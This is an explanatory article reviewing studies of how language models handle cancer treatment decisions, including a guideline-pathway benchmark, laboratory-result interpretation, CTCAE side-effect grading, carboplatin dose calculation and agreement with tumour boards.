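| Parallel options | FOLFOX or CAPOX (capecitabine and oxaliplatin) for stage III colon cancer | 920 | 49.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21.7% |
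| Missing information | An EGFR antibody is an option, but RAS and BRAF are unknown | 348 | 24.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 47.4% |
| Evidence needed to choose a pathway | Melanoma in a lymph node, which could mean observation or immunotherapy | 69 | 44.8% (Minimax M2.7) | 34.8% |
| Handoff to another part of the guideline | Breast cancer that has spread to the brain | 136 | 14.0% (GPT-5.5) | 77.2% |
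| Routing at the start | Liver cancer that could lead to surgery, a transplant or drugs | 110 | 19.1% (GPT-5.5) | 64.5% |

A program with fixed rules marks the answers. It uses no language model, so the same answer always gets the same mark, and anyone can trace how the mark was given.

### One item from question to score

The following invented item adapts the paper's missing-information example and follows its published marking rules. It describes Helen's cancer, fitness and intact mismatch repair, but gives no RAS or BRAF result. The reference answer is to stop and request both results.

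If a model recommends FOLFIRI with cetuximab when the reference decision is to stop, the program labels the answer "unsafe overreach". That regimen would later turn out to suit Helen, but the model didn't have the information to establish this when it answered.

Now suppose that the model stops and requests her RAS status, her DPYD result and a kidney test. The decision is right, so the program goes on to compare the requested facts with the reference. One of the three requests is in the reference, which gives a precision of 1/3. The model has requested one of the two facts in the reference, which gives a recall of 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

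F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

The real program also gives less weight to common words such as "status", so its figure would differ somewhat. It combines the decision and the content score into a verdict of correct, partial or incorrect, and only "correct" counts towards the headline results. This model should lose marks for omitting BRAF, but it also loses marks for requesting the DPYD result, which Helen's oncologist wanted before prescribing fluorouracil.

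The rule for the case reports is simpler. An answer is correct if its drugs match the reference with an F1 of at least 0.67, its aim of treatment matches, and it includes no drug that the reference rules out. If Helen's case were one of the reports, the reference would be FOLFIRI and cetuximab. Assuming that the program treats a named regimen as a single entry, a model that recommended FOLFOX and cetuximab would match one entry out of two and score 0.5. The answer would count as only partial, even though the regimen is equally acceptable. Recommending FOLFIRI without cetuximab would score higher, at 0.667.

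### What the nine models got right

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the NCCN items, with 37.2% correct. The next five models scored between 30% and 33%, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest, with 15.8%.

For 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%), none of the nine models gave a correct answer. The share was 35.7% for the NCCN items and 66% for the case reports. All nine models were correct on only 78 items. Choosing among the models' answers could raise accuracy to at most 57.9%. Reaching that figure would require someone who could always pick out a correct answer when at least one model gave it, and a person with that much expertise would have little need for the models.

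The models did worst on handoff items, where the patient had to change pathways. Six of the nine models scored below 3% on these items, including Qwen 3.6-Plus, which got none right. Every model got the same nine NCCN items wrong, without even partial credit, and all nine were about handoffs or routing.

The models differed greatly in whether their wrong answers were cautious or rash. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose to treat the patient or put them on a pathway on 27% and 33% of items. The other seven models did so on 5% to 9%, and otherwise asked for more information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had unsafe commitment rates of about 21%, compared with 4% to 8% for the rest. This rate sums two labels, one for acting when the reference answer is to stop and one for choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible for it. One answer can carry more than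 one label, so the share of items affected may be somewhat below 21%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, but in 6.0% of the case-report items it recommended a drug that the reference ruled out, a higher rate than any other model's.

### A newer model that scored lower

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 15.8% on the NCCN items, compared with 23.0% for the older model. Answers labelled as unsafe overreach rose from 56 to 158, and premature commitments rose from 48 to 173. Answers that stopped to ask for evidence fell from 155 to four.

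The newer model did better, however, on handoffs, where the score rose from 1.5% to 7.4%, and on routing, where it rose from 0.9% to 10.0%. It gained about 18 correct answers on these two types of item and lost about 132 on the types where the right answer is usually to ask for more information. The overall fall therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of items. The two versions scored almost the same on the case reports.

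The researchers attribute the change to tuning for "agentic" behaviour, meaning training a model to finish tasks with less back-and-forth. They may be right, but they compared only finished products, and Google changed many things between the two versions, so the benchmark can't show which change made the model more decisive. The cause matters less to a hospital than the effect, which is that an upgrade changed how often the model acted without enough information. A hospital could not have learned this from the model's score on a medical exam.

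### Right reasoning, wrong decision

Models mentioned the correct next step in their written reasoning but didn't adopt it in their final answer in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The researchers call this a knowledge-to-action gap and regard it as a failure to decide, not a lack of knowledge.

Some of these cases are probably failures to decide. But the program finds them by matching text, and a model that lists four possible steps will often include the right one without identifying it as right. The rate was highest in the cautious Qwen 3.6-Plus and lowest in the decisive Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as one would expect if cautious models list more possibilities. A clinician would have to read the reasoning to tell whether a model had identified the right step or only mentioned it.

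### How far to trust the 42%

None of the nine models gave a fully correct answer on 845 items (42.1%). On 481 of these, all nine models' answers were rated "partial" rather than wrong. Most of these partial answers weren't close to correct, though, and the average content score across the 845 items was 0.09 out of 1.

The researchers asked two oncologists to check the program's verdicts on a sample of 225 items, and they agreed with 93.1% of them. All the disagreements were about whether an answer was partial or correct. That sounds reassuring, but an item counts as unsolved only if all nine of its verdicts fall short of correct, so small error rates add up. One oncologist agreed with 97.3% of the "partial" verdicts and the other with 91.0%. If the program's errors were independent, the chance that all nine "partial" verdicts on an item would stand is:

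0.973⁹ ≈ 0.78 for the first oncologist, and 0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43 for the second

On those assumptions, between about 22% and 57% of the all-partial items would contain at least one answer that an oncologist would have passed. The true share is probably lower, because oncologists would be unlikely to upgrade answers with a content score near zero. The oncologists also thought that some of the "correct" verdicts were too generous, which pushes the count the other way. Given these uncertainties, the 42.1% is only a rough estimate.

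Word matching adds to this uncertainty. For items where the model should proceed, the program compares the words of the answer with those of the guideline and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. The program also uses a dictionary of synonyms for missing facts and checks for contradictions, but it can still fail a correct step that is worded unusually.

The mix of items matters even more. By the researchers' count, about 84% of the NCCN items (1,337 of 1,586) require more information before anyone acts, which favors cautious models. A model that always asked for more information would choose the right kind of decision on all of those items, although it would still have to request the right facts. It would also get every handoff and routing item wrong.

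This casts some doubt on the main finding. Only 249 NCCN items call for the model to proceed or to route the patient. If the seven cautious models' rates of 5% to 9% refer to the NCCN items, each model made only about 80 to 140 such decisions. Even with perfect judgement, they could have got no more than a third to a little over half of the 249 right. Some of the weakness at finding pathways may therefore be reluctance to commit to one. Reluctance can't explain all of it, because the cautious models scored far below that maximum, and the two decisive models, which made many more such decisions, still failed more than 80% of these items.

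The 920 parallel-option items are also puzzling. The paper defines them as choosing the option that suits the patient, but counts all of them among the items that call for more information. Yet in discussing the knowledge-to-action gap, it treats asking for more information at such a point as a failure. If the reference answer is to stop, then picking FOLFIRI for Helen without asking about her fingers would count as unsafe overreach, even though NCCN allows FOLFIRI. Some of the "unsafe" commitments would then be fairly harmless. Choosing a regimen without asking what the patient cares about is poor practice, but it's not as bad as giving an EGFR antibody to someone with a RAS mutation.

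Another language model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, did much of the work of turning the guidelines into items. It wasn't one of the nine models tested, so it gave none of them an obvious advantage, but it could have misread a flowchart and produced an unanswerable item. To check this, two other oncologists reviewed the reference answers to 80 of the unsolved items. Both could trace 76 of the answers to the guideline, and both judged only two to be wrong. This is good evidence that most of the unsolved NCCN items are sound. Some doubt remains about the nine hardest, because the paper classifies six of them as having an "ambiguous routing target", which could as easily be a flaw in the item as a difficulty the model failed to handle.

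The review included only three case reports, and their reference answers were noticeably less reliable, which is unsurprising because journals prefer unusual patients. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the case reports as testing whether a model can reproduce particular decisions, not whether it knows the guideline. Their headline figure of 42.1% still combines case reports and NCCN items, so the 35.7% for NCCN items is the better figure to quote.

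### No human score to compare

Oncologists checked the program's verdicts and the reference answers, but none of them answered the questions themselves. The paper also credits two of its authors with clinical adjudication, so the checks may not have been fully independent. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether 37.2% is poor. Specialists answering in the same rigid format, under the same marking rules, might also lose many marks for requesting a sensible extra test. They would probably do much better than 14% at noticing that a patient with brain metastases belongs in a different part of the guideline, but this is a guess.

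How often doctors follow guidelines in practice isn't a substitute for that score. Meyer, Bresler and colleagues put adherence to rectal cancer guidelines as low as 60% to 70%, but doctors often depart from a guideline on purpose, because the patient is frail or refuses an operation.

The BEACON study will provide a fairer comparison. Assistance Publique – Hôpitaux de Paris, the public hospital group in Paris, is recruiting for it, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry. The study will give the same 100 invented cases to tumour boards and six leading models. Two separate boards will review each type of cancer, so the study could also show how often boards disagree with each other.

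### Why the same model can score 97% and 16%

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on MedQA, 65.1% on Chen, Jiang and colleagues' cases when given the guideline, and 15.8% on the NCCN items. These scores can all be correct because each test requires the model to do a different amount of the work.

A recall question often specifies which branch of the guideline holds the answer. If someone asks what NCCN recommends for a left-sided metastatic tumour with wild-type RAS and BRAF, the model only has to supply the recommendation at the end of that branch. In the handoff items, the case falls under one part of the guideline and the answer is in another, so a model that continues from the text in front of it will tend to stay in the first part.

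The marking also differs. Meyer, Bresler and colleagues counted a score of 3 out of 5 as correct, while the benchmark's program gives no credit for a partial answer. This alone could explain a good part of the gap between 94% and 37%.

Finding the right pathway is also easy in some settings. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose which of their decision trees applied to each patient, and it was right 98% of the time. But a language model had written each patient description from the tree itself, so the description was likely to contain the features that identify the tree, starting with the type of cancer. Choosing between a leukaemia tree and a breast cancer tree is much easier than noticing, halfway through a patient's treatment, that a new scan has moved them to a different page of the guideline. A test on real records would come closer to that harder task. Unell and colleagues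 had oncologists mark the NCCN path in the records of 121 lung cancer patients.

### Could more training help?

The researchers conclude that the shared blind spot probably calls for a different system design rather than more training data. But they tested nine finished models at one point in time and trained none, so their results don't show what further training would do. Later in the paper, they list training on decisions that span several documents as a possible remedy. It is also unclear whether any of the nine companies had trained its model to move between guideline pathways. If none had, a shared weakness would be expected and would be little evidence of what training could achieve.

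The direct evidence on training is mixed. Li and colleagues further trained several models on the text of their 55 decision trees, and most improved only slightly. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had more success in *MedGuideX*, where they converted guideline recommendations from across medicine into small computer programs and used these to generate practice cases. In some cases, they changed one fact about the patient so that the correct decision changed too.

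On guidelines that the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 68.3%. The largest gain, from 49% to 61%, was on cases where the changed fact should change the decision. Training on ordinary questions and answers alone raised overall accuracy to 64.3%, so the special cases accounted for less than half of the improvement. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the test had only 300 cases, none specifically about moving between cancer pathways. The results do show that training can improve how well a model applies guideline rules, and that the type of training affects how much it improves.

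Scores can also change quickly between versions. GLM-5.1 came out two months after GLM-5 and scored 0.338 for matching the drugs in the case reports, up from 0.207. Its score on the NCCN items hardly changed.

None of these studies measured how well the models released in autumn 2026 follow guidelines. Some recent models were used only to help with the research. Shen and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to mark answers. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help turn guidelines into executable rules, but tested only small, older models. The newest models tested on the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark date from April 2026. The benchmark's items and marking program are public, and running the full set cost less than $40 even for the most expensive model, so a hospital or company could easily check whether newer models still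 fail at the same points.

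## Can models interpret laboratory results?

Many decisions in a guideline depend on a laboratory result. Before each cycle, Helen's oncologist tests her blood for neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, and platelets, which help blood to clot, because chemotherapy lowers both. Under a typical protocol, the oncologist postpones the cycle if the neutrophils fall below 1,000 or 1,500 per cubic millimetre. Creatinine and bilirubin show how well the kidneys and liver are clearing waste, which helps doctors choose a safe dose. Doctors also use laboratory results to grade the severity of many side effects, and a tumour marker such as CEA can suggest whether the treatment is working.

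Suppose Helen's neutrophil count is 900 per microlitre before her third cycle. Some laboratories would report this as 0.9, in billions per litre, so a model has to get the unit right. It also needs her earlier counts and the laboratory's reference range, which differs a little between laboratories. If the count was 500 three days ago, her bone marrow is recovering and she may only need to wait a week. But if she has a temperature of 38.5°C, a count of 900 is an emergency, because she may have an infection that her body can't fight.

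### The 2024 study of emergency patients

The claim that models "cannot interpret laboratory results" comes from *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024). The study used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain and turned out to have one of four non-cancer conditions: appendicitis (957), an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis, 648), pancreatitis (538) or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis, 257). The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and covered 2008 to 2019, according to the study's preprint.

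The rules on using these records barred the researchers from sending them to OpenAI or Google, so they couldn't test GPT-4. They tested five downloadable models, all built on Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. They gave three of these models individual laboratory results, each with its reference range, and asked whether the result was below, within or above the range.

| Model | Low results classified correctly | High results classified correctly |
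|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Random guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so Llama 2 Chat did worse than chance on low results and WizardLM on high ones. A spreadsheet can make this comparison without errors.

The models also diagnosed less accurately when given more information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 percentage points higher when it was given only the patient's history and blood tests than when it was also given the physical examination and scans. For cholecystitis, its accuracy was 18.5 points higher with only the history and scans. A doctor would already have to suspect the right diagnosis to know which results to leave out. Removing all the normal blood results also generally improved accuracy.

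Even the order of the information affected the models' accuracy. When the researchers rearranged the examination, blood tests and scans, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18.0 points. The largest differences for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. The best order varied by disease.

Four hospital doctors also diagnosed 80 of the cases, given all the information, and beat the five models by 16 to 25 points on average. The models did even worse when they had to request the information themselves. Llama 2 Chat's score, for example, fell from 58.8% to 45.5% across all the cases.

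This is good evidence about Llama 2 and the models built on it. The paper applies its findings to "current state-of-the-art LLMs", but that was too broad even when the researchers submitted the paper in January 2024, because GPT-4 had been available for ten months.

### Newer models on patients from the same hospital

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three much newer models on 546 emergency admissions to the same hospital. Each model ran inside an agent that requested examinations, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis. The table compares their accuracy on the four original conditions with that of the three Llama 2 models that had to request their own information.

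| Condition | Llama 2 models (Hager and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 75–82% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Cholecystitis | 34–48% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Diverticulitis | 34–46% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| Pancreatitis | 39–46% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different samples and different software around the models, and Bao and colleagues' sample had only 52 cases of pancreatitis. But these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from under 50% to over 90%. The newer models may also compare well with doctors. In earlier research that Bao and colleagues cite, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from an overlapping set of cases. The three models averaged 86% to 92% on the 546 admissions, although those included more diseases.

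Pancreatitis is the most relevant of the four conditions here because doctors diagnose it largely from two blood enzymes, lipase and amylase. OASST requested these enzymes in only 56.5% of Hager and colleagues' pancreatitis cases. Bao and colleagues also built Decision2Care, a system that gives a probability for each possible decision instead of writing text. When they withheld the lipase and amylase results, its accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while withholding the scans or the routine blood tests made no difference. Decision2Care therefore relied on the right results. The three language models may do the same, but this experiment didn't test them.

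Pancreatitis is one of the easier conditions to recognise from laboratory results because the lipase is usually several times the upper limit of normal. Smaller differences can matter in chemotherapy, where a difference of 0.4 in the creatinine can change the dose by a third.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the low, normal or high test on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the 2,400 cases to study diagnosis by agents, for example in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026). *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) introduces a successor with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. Current models would probably get nearly all the questions in the original test right, but this is a guess, and the test would be easy to repeat.

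### Grading side effects

Oncologists grade side effects on a US scale called the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Treatment protocols often tie an action to a grade, such as delaying the next cycle or lowering the dose. The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (July 2025) changed the grades for several blood counts. The table compares its neutrophil grades with the older ones, as reproduced in a journal supplement, *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events v5.0 for hematological adverse events*.

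| Neutrophils per cubic millimetre | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,500 to the lower limit of normal | Grade 1 | No grade |
| 1,000 to 1,499 | Grade 2 | Grade 1 |
| 500 to 999 | Grade 3 | Grade 2 |
| 100 to 499 | Grade 4 | Grade 3 |
| Below 100 | Grade 4 | Grade 4 |

Helen's neutrophil count of 900 is grade 3 under version 5 of CTCAE but only grade 2 under version 6. Suppose her protocol was written before version 6 and calls for a lower dose after a grade 3 fall in neutrophils. A model that grades her by version 6 would wrongly leave the dose unchanged. A model may also apply the old grades to a new protocol, because most writing about CTCAE predates version 6.

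Both versions will remain in use for years. SWOG's *CTCAE V6 Q & A* (2025), from a US network that runs cancer trials, confirms that older studies will not switch to the new version. ASCO's pocket guideline on immunotherapy side effects uses the version 5 cut-offs. The National Cancer Institute expects to release version 7 between 2027 and 2030. The change also affects anyone who asks a model to compare drugs. In *Same labs*, the oncologist Hornstein expects trials to report fewer severe falls in blood counts even for the same drug, so a newer drug could look safer than an older one only because the grading changed.

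Some grades depend on more than one number. If Helen had a temperature of 38.5°C as well as a count of 900, she would have febrile neutropenia under version 6, which is at least grade 3. The grade for bilirubin depends on the patient's baseline. If bilirubin was normal before treatment, a rise to 3.2 times the upper limit of normal is grade 3. If liver metastases had already raised it to twice the limit, the same result is only 1.6 times the baseline, which is grade 2. A model given only today's result cannot determine which grade applies.

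Most studies of how well models grade side effects have used doctors' notes rather than blood results. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that models were better at detecting a side effect than at grading it. One GPT-4 system sorted chemotherapy side effects into broad classes with 82% to 86% accuracy but did worse on exact grades. In another study, a model found about 95% of the immune-related side effects, but only about 15% of its alerts were correct, so a pharmacist would have had to dismiss more than five false alarms for each real case. None of the 19 studies checked whether the grade led to the right action, such as holding a dose.

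The best recent evidence comes from *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. At each decision point, each model was given only the information the doctors had at the time. Another language model then marked its answer against a list of requirements for that patient. The marking model agreed with clinicians on 80% of the items, while the clinicians agreed with one another on 84%.

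On 103 decisions about side effects, the best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 83.9 out of 100. Across all 30 models, 26.2% of the required assessments of the patient's condition, such as how severe a side effect was, were missing and 8.2% were wrong. A doctor who checks only what a model has written could easily miss the omissions.

Giving the models a detailed checklist improved about half of their decisions on side effects. But in 30% of those improved answers, the model also made more claims that the record didn't support. One answer added a proper grade for the patient's sore mouth, but it also reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed and advised interrupting radiotherapy.

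These scores combine blood results with symptoms such as a sore mouth, so they don't show how well the models handled the blood results alone. Hager and colleagues tested models on reference ranges, but no oncology study seems to have tested current models on CTCAE grading with a large set of blood counts whose grades are known. A hospital wouldn't need a language model to grade plain blood counts, because a short program with the cut-offs from the right CTCAE version would always assign the correct grade.

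### Tumour markers

There is even less evidence on how well models interpret tumour markers. A patient's CEA can rise for a few weeks at the start of a chemotherapy that is working, and different laboratories' tests can give different values for the same blood sample. A single rise therefore means little without the dates, the earlier values and the scan. There seems to be no good test of whether current models can tell a brief rise from real progression.

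Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they studied nasopharyngeal cancer, which doctors monitor with a blood test for Epstein-Barr virus DNA. For follow-up visits, the 30 models left out 31.8% of the evidence their answers should have used, but that figure covers scans and examinations as well as the virus test. In one example, the model discussed the scans and the viral DNA but didn't recommend looking at the nasopharynx with a camera. It also drew firmer conclusions than the evidence allowed, though one example can't show how often such errors happen.

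### Working out a carboplatin dose

A single blood result affects the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug that doctors often use for ovarian and lung cancer. The kidneys remove most of the drug, so patients with poor kidney function need less. Doctors choose a target for the patient's total exposure to the drug over time, called the area under the curve (AUC). *Pharmacokinetic Study of Carboplatin Using Various Overweight-Correcting Dosing Algorithms and Biomarkers* gives the usual targets as 4 to 7.

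Consider a 68-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Her doctor has chosen a target AUC of 5. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates her creatinine clearance, with a factor of 0.85 for women:

Clearance = (140 − 68) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.2) = 42.5 mL/min

The Calvert formula then gives the dose. It adds 25 to the clearance because some carboplatin leaves the body by other routes:

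Dose = 5 × (42.5 + 25) = 337.5, or about 338 mg

A model could go wrong here in its reading, its calculation or its judgement, as in these examples:

| What goes wrong | Kind of error | Dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 338 mg | – |
| Creatinine of 0.8 used instead of 1.2 | Reading | 444 mg | 31% more |
| Factor of 0.85 left out | Calculation | 375 mg | 11% more |
| The 25 left out | Calculation | 213 mg | 37% less |
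| Target AUC lowered to 4 because her kidneys are weak | Judgement | 270 mg | 20% less |

The 0.8 could easily be a real result from last year. The mistake is dangerous because the extra drug could cause a severe fall in her platelets, and 444 mg is an ordinary dose of carboplatin, so it wouldn't look wrong. A mix-up of units would be easier to spot. Laboratories in many countries would report her creatinine as 106 micromoles per litre, and a model that put 106 into the formula would get a dose of about 127 mg, which a pharmacist would probably question.

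The formula has already reduced the dose to allow for her kidney function. *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction (ADDIKD)* (Sandhu, Adattini and colleagues, 2025) advises against lowering the target AUC as well, because the treatment might then work less well.

Even 338 mg depends on a judgement about how to measure her kidney function. Calvert and colleagues derived their formula in 1989 from 31 patients whose kidney function they measured directly with a radioactive tracer, according to *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity*. Sandhu and colleagues also prefer a direct measurement, especially if the aim is to cure the patient or an estimate is likely to be unreliable. Where this isn't practical, they recommend the newer CKD-EPI estimate, adjusted for body size, over Cockcroft-Gault.

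If this woman is 160 cm tall, the 2021 version of CKD-EPI gives her a clearance of about 46.5 mL/min and a dose of 358 mg, 6% more than the 338 mg from Cockcroft-Gault. Cockcroft-Gault often gives too high a dose, but for her it gives the lower one. An answer of 338 mg meets the standards of many hospitals, because a lot of prescribing software still uses Cockcroft-Gault by default.

### What a calculator can fix

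Early chatbots made arithmetic mistakes. In *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*, ChatGPT wrote out the Cockcroft-Gault formula for a patient and gave a creatinine clearance of 36.3 mL/min, but the values it used give 32.6. It also assumed the unit of the creatinine measurement without asking.

The usual benchmark for this kind of work is MedCalc-Bench, which gives a model a patient's notes and asks for the result of one of 55 medical calculators. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. For example, a misspelt word caused a comorbidity score to leave out the points for liver disease.

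Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the models the formula along with the question. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also use search and other tools, solved most of the questions GLM-4.6V still got wrong. Assuming it would also have solved the ones GLM-4.6V got right, it would have scored at least 94.7%. Most of the benchmark's difficulty therefore came from remembering formulas, which doctors can look up.

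*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version of the benchmark to measure how much a calculator helps. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the task. It scored 69.5% when it did everything itself and 86.7% when it only had to find the values in the notes and pass them to a calculator program. Some of the gain is due to GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which wrote the calculator programs.

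With the calculator, the model still got 146 of the 1,100 answers wrong. In 80 of these, it misread the notes. For instance, it did not infer that a patient taking atorvastatin had high cholesterol, so the heart risk score it calculated was too low. The model extracted 97.5% of the individual values correctly, but most calculations need several values, and one error can make the answer wrong.

In the other 66, the model had found the right values and the fault came later, sometimes only in the rounding or format of the answer. A more serious fault occurred in a program that converts steroid doses. It searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated one drug as the other and gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. GPT-5.5 had tested each program on only eight examples. A hospital should therefore use a calculator that its pharmacists have checked rather than let a model write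 a new one.

A model also has to use the calculator. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks that had vaguer instructions and required them to search a patient database and work through several steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 33.9% of the calculations right, and some models tended not to use the tools they had. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that software should run the calculation automatically instead of leaving the choice to the model.

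Software can also prevent some reading errors. If the hospital's system sends the latest creatinine straight to the calculator with its unit and date, the model can't use last year's 0.8 by mistake. This doesn't work for facts that appear only in a letter or a nurse's note, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will mention what matters. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a model that left out a very high lactate, a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen, when explaining a cancer patient's blood results. A simple rule that flags every abnormal result would have caught it.

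Errors of judgement are much harder to prevent with a calculator. *User Beware*, a 2026 study, found six free chatbots inaccurate and inconsistent on drug doses for patients with damaged kidneys. One of its test cases is a 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg who needs an antibiotic and has passed no urine for 24 hours. Her creatinine was 1.5 yesterday and is 3.0 today. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives her a clearance of 27 mL/min, and a calculator will get this right every time. But the formula works only when creatinine is steady. Hers has doubled in a day because her kidneys have almost stopped working, so her true clearance is close to zero.

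## Does agreement with doctors show that a model is right?

Decisions such as whether to operate on a liver tumour can't be checked by calculation, as a carboplatin dose can, so researchers usually compare the model's advice with what doctors decided. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which used a tumour board's decisions as the reference.

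The method is popular because it takes little work to set up. Hospitals already have records of what each board decided, so nobody has to write an answer key, and the cases usually come from real patients. High concordance does show that a model can turn a written case summary into the kind of plan that specialists at that hospital would make.

The board and the model can both be wrong, and a disagreement lowers the model's score even if the model was right. Only four of the 31 studies systematically separated minor differences from clinically important ones, so in the others a small change in dose could count the same as a missed operation. Only eight reported hiding from the raters which recommendations came from the model.

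### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which came before LLMs, had good concordance with doctors but still gave unsafe advice. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Watson's knowledge came mainly from NCCN's guidelines and from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that Watson agreed with a tumour board in India on 93% of breast cancers and 96.4% of lung cancers. Across the 26 studies that Wu and colleagues found, concordance ranged from 23% to 96%.

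In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The documents attributed the errors to Watson's training, which used a few hypothetical cases and the advice of a few specialists (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*).

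The favourable studies couldn't rule out dangerous advice, since even 93% agreement leaves 7% of cases where it could occur. The scoring could also be generous. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counted a match if the board's choice was either "recommended" or "for consideration", so Watson didn't have to rank it first. However, some disagreements had little to do with the quality of the advice; in China, the main reason was cost.

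### Agreement by chance

A model can also agree with a tumour board often and still not be very useful. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, compared four models with a Korean tumour board on 107 decisions about cancers of the bile ducts, pancreas and nearby tissue. The models chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests. Their average agreement with the board over four attempts at each case ranged from 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 72% for Gemini 3 Pro.

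However, the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would therefore agree with the board 72% of the time. It would also fail to recommend surgery for all 25 patients for whom the board recommended it.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the model's share of answers for each option by the board's share and adding the results gives pₑ. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

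The program that always answers "chemotherapy" has a share of 1 for chemotherapy and 0 for everything else, so:

pₑ = (1 × 0.72) + 0 = 0.72

κ = (0.72 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0

On its first attempt, GPT-4o agreed with the board in 78 cases, only one more than this program would. But GPT-4o's kappa was 0.43, because it varied its answers from patient to patient and matched the board more often than expected by chance.

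The table adds results from *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026), which compared two models with the tumor board at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. Half of the 100 patients had bile duct or gallbladder cancer, and the rest had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver.

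| Cases | Model | Agreement | Agreement from always giving the board's commonest answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 bile duct and pancreatic (Jo and colleagues, first answers) | GPT-4o | 72.9% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.0% | 0.29 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 72.0% | 0.12 |
| 50 bile duct and gallbladder (Palzer and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 80% | 56% | 0.69 |
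| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 56% | 0.43 |
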